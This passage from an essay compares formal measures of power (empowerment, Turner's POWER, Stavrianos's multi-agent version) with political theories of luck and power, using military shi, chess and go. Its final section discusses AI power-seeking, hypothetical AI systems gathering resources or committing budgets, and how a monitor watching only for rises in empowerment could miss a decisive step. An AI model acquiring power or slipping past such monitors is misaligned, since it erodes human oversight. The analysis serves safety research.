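All these outcomes are permanent. For POWER, each outcome gets its own random reward between 0 and 1, the distribution Turner and colleagues use in most of their examples.

| Position | Chance of success | Option count | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.9 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.65 |
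| Valley | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.55 |
| Bridge standing | 0.3 | 3 | 1 | (1 + 0.298)/2 ≈ 0.65 |
| Bridge burned | 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Starving enemy | 0.9 | 2 | 0 | 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.50 |

A successful attack from the ridge reveals which target the general chose, but a defeat looks the same whichever he chose. He therefore has 0.9 bits, compared with one bit if attacks never failed. In the POWER column, the better of two random rewards averages 2/3, and a single random reward, such as the one for defeat, averages 1/2.

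The calculation is longer if the bridge is left standing. If fighting is worth x to the general, the better of x and a random reward for withdrawing averages (1 + x²)/2. The value of x is 0.3 times the reward for victory plus 0.7 times the reward for defeat. The average of x² is therefore 0.25 + (0.3² + 0.7²)/12, or about 0.298.

The option count is the same on the ridge and in the valley because it doesn't include how likely each outcome is. Empowerment and POWER are both higher on the ridge, so they do reflect position. But POWER is only 0.10 higher there, although attacks from the ridge succeed three times as often. The difference is small because defeat ranks above taking the town under half of all random goals, and the general in the valley is well placed to pursue those goals.

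At the river, empowerment and POWER both rank the positions in the reverse order of their chances of victory. A general with a bridge has a full bit of empowerment, because anyone who saw the outcome would know whether he had fought or withdrawn. He would have that bit even if he were certain to lose the fight.

The starving enemy is the hardest case for both measures. An army with a nine-in-ten chance of being destroyed whatever its general did would have the same scores as the army facing that enemy, zero bits and a POWER of 0.50. Neither measure counts events that are already going the general's way, like a stone that has begun to roll.

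The definition of POWER allows the general to have only one goal, and the results are then very different. If reaching one particular success is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, POWER equals the chance of success in every row of the table. Burning the bridge then raises POWER, and the enemy's starvation raises it by as much as it raises the chance of success. So the formula can express something close to shi, but only if we already know what the general wants.

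Tarsney treats these cases more cautiously by comparing the probabilities an agent can bring about. Suppose the generals can also lose on purpose. The general on the ridge can then match the valley general's 0.3 chance of taking the town by attacking a third of the time and deliberately losing otherwise. He can do everything the other general can, and more, so the ridge gives more power.

The same comparison doesn't rank the two positions at the river, because no strategy gives a 0.6 chance of victory with the bridge standing, and none gets the army home with the bridge burned. No ranking seems better than a wrong one, but it also means that a theory of power built this way doesn't account for the most famous trick in the *Art of War*.

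### Power or luck?

The political theorist Brian Barry would have called the general with the starving enemy lucky. In a 1980 article on whether it is better to be powerful or lucky, he defined luck as the chance of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as how much trying adds to that chance. Lukes and Haglund (2005) explain in *Power and Luck* that Barry thought an actor has more power the more opposition he can overcome. In their example, if Mexico's interests happen to be closer than Costa Rica's to those of the United States, Mexico will get its way more often, which makes it luckier but not more powerful.

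By these definitions, the general's luck is 0.9 and his decisiveness is zero. Suppose the general on the ridge would win one time in ten if he sat still. He then has the same 0.9 chance of success, but 0.1 of it is luck and 0.8 is decisiveness.

The political scientist Keith Dowding developed this idea with a test that suits war well. He defined power as the chance of getting what you want if you act, across possible worlds that differ only in what other people want. A lucky actor does well only until somebody challenges him, because he can't respond. Suppose the starving army decides to break into a village granary. The general has some power if he can burn the granary first, but if he can only watch, he was merely lucky that nobody had thought of it earlier.

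Dowding also described "systematic luck", which comes with a position in society. In his example, capitalists in a democracy get what they want without having to intervene, because governments that face an election every few years won't attempt a change to socialism. A kingdom surrounded by mountains would be systematically lucky in this sense. So would a general who benefits from the *Huainanzi*'s shi of circumstance, in which the enemy is tired, hungry or frozen, unless he helped cause the enemy's condition.

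Lukes and Haglund object that calling luck "systematic" stretches the word too far and explains nothing. Their better objection is that people's earlier choices created social positions and keep them in existence, though a position can look like an accident if we consider only the present. They point to the Scandinavian countries, where political decisions gave capitalists a different share of power than elsewhere.

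The same point applies to the starving enemy. Suppose that in the autumn the general could either burn the enemy's stores, which would give him his 0.9 chance of victory, or leave them alone, which would give him a 0.1 chance. Before he decides, he has about 0.53 bits of empowerment and a POWER of 0.63 (0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3), if he looks far enough ahead. Burning the stores raises his chance of victory from 0.1 to 0.9 but reduces his empowerment to zero and his POWER to 0.50.

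In the autumn his decisiveness was 0.8, so he certainly had power then. By winter he has the result of that power, which he can no longer affect. This seems the right description, and I see no reason for Dowding to reject it, since Dowding could count the autumn's choice as power and the winter's good fortune as luck.

Han Fei's distinction between the shi that comes from circumstance and the shi that people set up is much like Barry's distinction between luck and power. Military writers were less strict. The *Huainanzi* counts the enemy's hunger as shi regardless of who caused it, so the word covers both luck and power in Barry's sense.

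Lukes and Haglund think that one can be powerful without acting, and that acting can even be a sign of weakness. They cite the United States under George W. Bush, which showed its power by declining to ratify the Kyoto climate agreement. This sounds like Sun Tzu's preference for winning without a battle. But they add that power shown by not acting implies the ability to act. The general in the snow has no action that would change anything, so he has no power left even on their broad view.

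Dowding's other main idea, "social power", fits the burned bridge better. It is the ability to change other people's incentives deliberately, as a general does to his own soldiers when he burns a bridge. Dowding also thinks groups often fail because their members can't coordinate, even when nobody is stopping them. *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, a later reply to commentators on his book, still connects powerlessness with coordination problems. Lukes and Haglund answer that powerful people often create these problems. Han Xin is a good example. He used the river to give each of his own men a reason to stand with the others, then used the red flags to make each Zhao soldier want to run before the others did.

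The table can't show this, because it represents an army as one agent. Burning the bridge benefits the general by taking an option away from thousands of soldiers.

In his 1987 philosophical study of power, Peter Morriss distinguished ability from "ableness". Roughly, a person's ability is what he could do in suitable conditions, and his ableness is what he can do in his actual conditions. The crossbowmen at Maling had the ability to hit a man a hundred paces away, but they weren't able to hit Pang Juan until he struck a light. The armies on the ridge and in the valley may likewise have equal ability but different ableness. Shi mostly concerns ableness, since it depends on conditions outside the soldiers.

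Morriss also thought it a mistake to reduce power to the resources that carry it, which he called the vehicle fallacy. Dowding replies that this is no fallacy if we measure the resources relationally. A general would then count soldiers only in relation to the enemy's soldiers and the ground between the two armies, and that measurement would already include much of shi.

Some philosophers define an ability as a disposition to do something when one tries. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that this view has some of the same problems as the older analysis it was meant to replace. The starving enemy is a simple difficulty for the dispositional view. A general facing such an enemy will probably win if he tries, so he seems to have the ability, but he would also win without trying. Barry's comparison between trying and not trying rules him out.

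### Counting moves

Board games offer a clearer test than war, because anyone can count the legal moves. In go, a player may place a stone on almost any empty point. The exceptions are recaptures forbidden by the ko rule and moves that capture nothing and leave the new stone and any friendly stones connected to it with no adjacent empty point. Black and White can therefore play on nearly all the same points.

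In an artificial Go position where White fills the third line and Black the fourth, the 104 stones leave 257 empty points, and either player could legally play on any of them. Each player therefore has about 8 bits of empowerment over a single move. These figures would be the same if one player's stones were in a useless clump, so they hardly show who is ahead.

In chess the number of legal moves is more informative. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed a formula for a computer to judge a chess position. A queen was worth nine pawns, a rook five, and each extra legal move a tenth of a pawn. The same year, the psychiatrist Eliot Slater presented a study of master games in which winners tended to have more legal moves than losers, with a larger gap later in the game.

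The later gap is hard to interpret, because a winning player has often captured several pieces, and captured pieces can't move. But a well-placed chess piece also usually has more moves, so counting moves partly measures position. On an empty board, a knight has eight moves from the center and two from a corner, and a queen has 27 from the center and 21 from a corner. Counting a piece's moves doesn't measure position in go, because stones don't move once placed.

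Even in chess, having more options than the opponent does not always mean having a better position near the end of the game. The game is a draw if the player whose turn it is has no legal move and his king is not under attack, so a careless player with an extra queen can throw away a win by taking away his opponent's last move. Players also sacrifice a queen, and all the moves it could have made, to force checkmate.

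Modern programs estimate the chance of winning more directly. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, included a neural network trained to predict the winner from the position on the board. In the terms used above, this prediction is POWER for a player with one goal, except that it estimates the result between strong players rather than what a perfect player could achieve. Go players had judged positions in roughly this way from experience for centuries.

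### When the enemy also chooses

POWER in its original form describes one agent in a world that follows fixed rules. Jacob Stavrianos, working with Alexander Turner, extended it to several agents who choose at the same time. Each player learns his own goal, which the theory calls his type, and picks an action. His reward can depend on what everyone does. The definition is:

POWER(i, σ) = E[max f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)]

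Here σ lists every player's strategy, and σ₋ᵢ is the same list without player i. The function f gives player i's expected reward if his type is t, he chooses action a, and the others keep to their strategies. He picks the best action for each type, and E averages over the types he might have. The definition thus measures how well he could do by responding perfectly to the others' actual strategies.

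Stavrianos proves that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c. The sum equals c exactly when every player is already making his best response to the others, which is called a Nash equilibrium. This follows because each player's best available action earns at least as much as the one he chooses, and the rewards for the chosen actions add up to c.

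An invented example shows where the extra POWER comes from. An invader picks the north or the south pass, and a defender guards one of them. The defender gets a point if they meet, and the invader gets it otherwise, so c is 1. If both toss a fair coin, each has a POWER of 0.5. If the defender instead guards the north 70 percent of the time while the invader still tosses his coin, the invader's POWER is 0.7, because he could win 70 percent of the time by always going south. The defender's is still 0.5, so the total is 1.2. The extra 0.2 is what the invader could gain from the defender's habit if he noticed it.

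In chess, two beginners both have the POWER to win, because a perfect player could beat either of them. Stavrianos admits that it seems odd for the players' total POWER to fall as they improve. He explains that a player who improves gives others fewer mistakes to exploit. Still, most people would hesitate to call two bad generals more powerful than two good ones.

The definition agrees surprisingly well with the fourth chapter of the *Art of War*. A player's POWER depends only on the other players' strategies, so by playing better he can reduce their POWER but not raise his own. Sun Tzu likewise says that good fighters make themselves impossible to beat and then wait for the enemy to become beatable. His advice to be formless also fits, since a defender who chooses by coin toss leaves the invader with the least POWER.

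This version also counts the enemy's starvation in the general's favor. If both generals want only to win, the lucky one has a POWER of 0.9 and his opponent 0.1. The improvement comes from giving them opposed goals, since the earlier calculation allowed the general to want anything, including his own defeat.

But the players in this model each choose once, at the same time, so it leaves out the weeks Zhao She spent behind his fortifications. Stavrianos planned to extend it to sequences of choices. The model also assumes that the other players' strategies are known, whereas commanders need spies to discover the enemy's plans and use feints to hide their own.

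War is only roughly a constant-sum game. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a follow-up to Stavrianos's work, places constant-sum games at one extreme and games in which everyone gets the same reward at the other. POWER is scarce in constant-sum games but not in games with a shared reward. Tarsney illustrates the cooperative extreme with friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but each is so meek that he would accept any topping another suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it.

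Sun Tzu advises an army that has surrounded its enemy to leave a gap. The gap gives the enemy an extra option, but the attacker expects to do better as a result. The trapped soldiers may also prefer it, since some of them will get away.

### Redefining options

Someone who thinks shi is just a matter of options could reasonably reply that simply counting options was too crude, and that perhaps shi is the ability to reach more outcomes with little effort and despite resistance.

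If we count only the successes a general can achieve at least half the time, the ridge offers two and the valley none, which is the right order. Considering losses strengthens the case, because a good position now often means more options later. In the Lanchester example, the united army still had most of its men after destroying the ten detachments, so it could continue the campaign. An army that had won the same battle with 500 survivors could do little but go home.

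The river example is harder to explain by counting the outcomes a general can guarantee. He can guarantee only withdrawal if the bridge stands and only victory if it is burned. The count is one in both cases, although his army is more likely to win with the bridge burned.

Someone who equates good position with many options could count beatable enemies instead of outcomes. Suppose the general might meet any of ten enemies, and his chance of winning is the share of them he could beat. He can beat three with the bridge standing and six with it burned. This measure is close to Barry's idea that power is the range of opposition one can overcome. An army that won't run may also give its general more options, since he can trust it to hold a line while his cavalry rides around the enemy.

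He might add that burning the bridge was itself an option. A general who can still withdraw, fight with the bridge standing, or burn it and fight has a POWER of about 0.67, which is higher than in either row of the table because he hasn't yet given up any options. On this view, Han Xin had the most options just before he sent his men to the river, and then gave up some of those options for a better chance of the outcome he wanted.

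This account of the exchange seems right, but if Han Xin gave up options and gained shi, the two are not the same. Someone who equates them can avoid this conclusion only by also counting the enemies Han Xin could beat as options.

Gallow identified the problem with that move in a related debate. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, he says that if we define power as the ability to pursue our ends effectively and without sacrifice, it becomes trivially true that power is useful. Similarly, if "options" covers everything that makes victory easier or more likely, shi will always count as options, whatever happens in a battle. Tarsney thinks such simple results can still be informative, because they show how much an agent would risk to gain power. But his results use a definition of power that doesn't mention any particular goal, whereas this definition of options refers to victory.

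The reply also doesn't explain why the ridge is an advantage. The general can reach more outcomes from there because the enemy has to climb and his own men don't. Counting his options shows how many things he can do, but to learn why he can do them, or how to get his next army into the same position, we have to look at the slope.

### What this suggests about AI

The implication for AI is an inference from these cases, and nobody has proved it. A theorem about keeping options open does not necessarily predict how an agent will behave if it improves its position for one goal.

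The theorem covers most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, but as Thorstad points out, an agent maximizes its own values, not rearrangements of them. In his example, an agent that values being shut down at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down, even though swapping two of its values would send it into one of the rooms. By the same reasoning, an agent that wanted only to win a battle would burn the bridge, even if most rearrangements of its goal favored leaving the bridge alone.

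An AI system could do something similar in business. Suppose a company tells it to win a particular contract, and it commits the whole budget to one bid. It then has fewer options and is worse placed for most other goals, but is more likely to win the contract. The theorem doesn't rule out this behavior, but gives no reason to expect it.

Such an agent might still collect options early, before it knows which ones it will need. The general had the most POWER before he decided about the bridge. An AI system gathering resources at the start of a task therefore wouldn't show that it will keep its options open later.

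This could matter to anyone monitoring AI systems for signs that they are gaining power. In the autumn and winter version of the starving enemy, empowerment fell from 0.53 bits to zero as victory became likely. A monitor that flagged only increases in empowerment would have missed the decisive step.

A monitor that looked for changes in both directions might do better. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes attainable utility preservation, a training method that rewards an agent for its task but penalizes it for changing its ability to complete a range of other tasks. In small simulated worlds, agents trained this way behaved cautiously even when the other tasks were randomly generated. This penalty could apply to burning the stores, because doing so would sharply change what the general could still achieve. But it might also apply to harmless commitments,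 such as using the last of the flour to bake the bread someone asked for.
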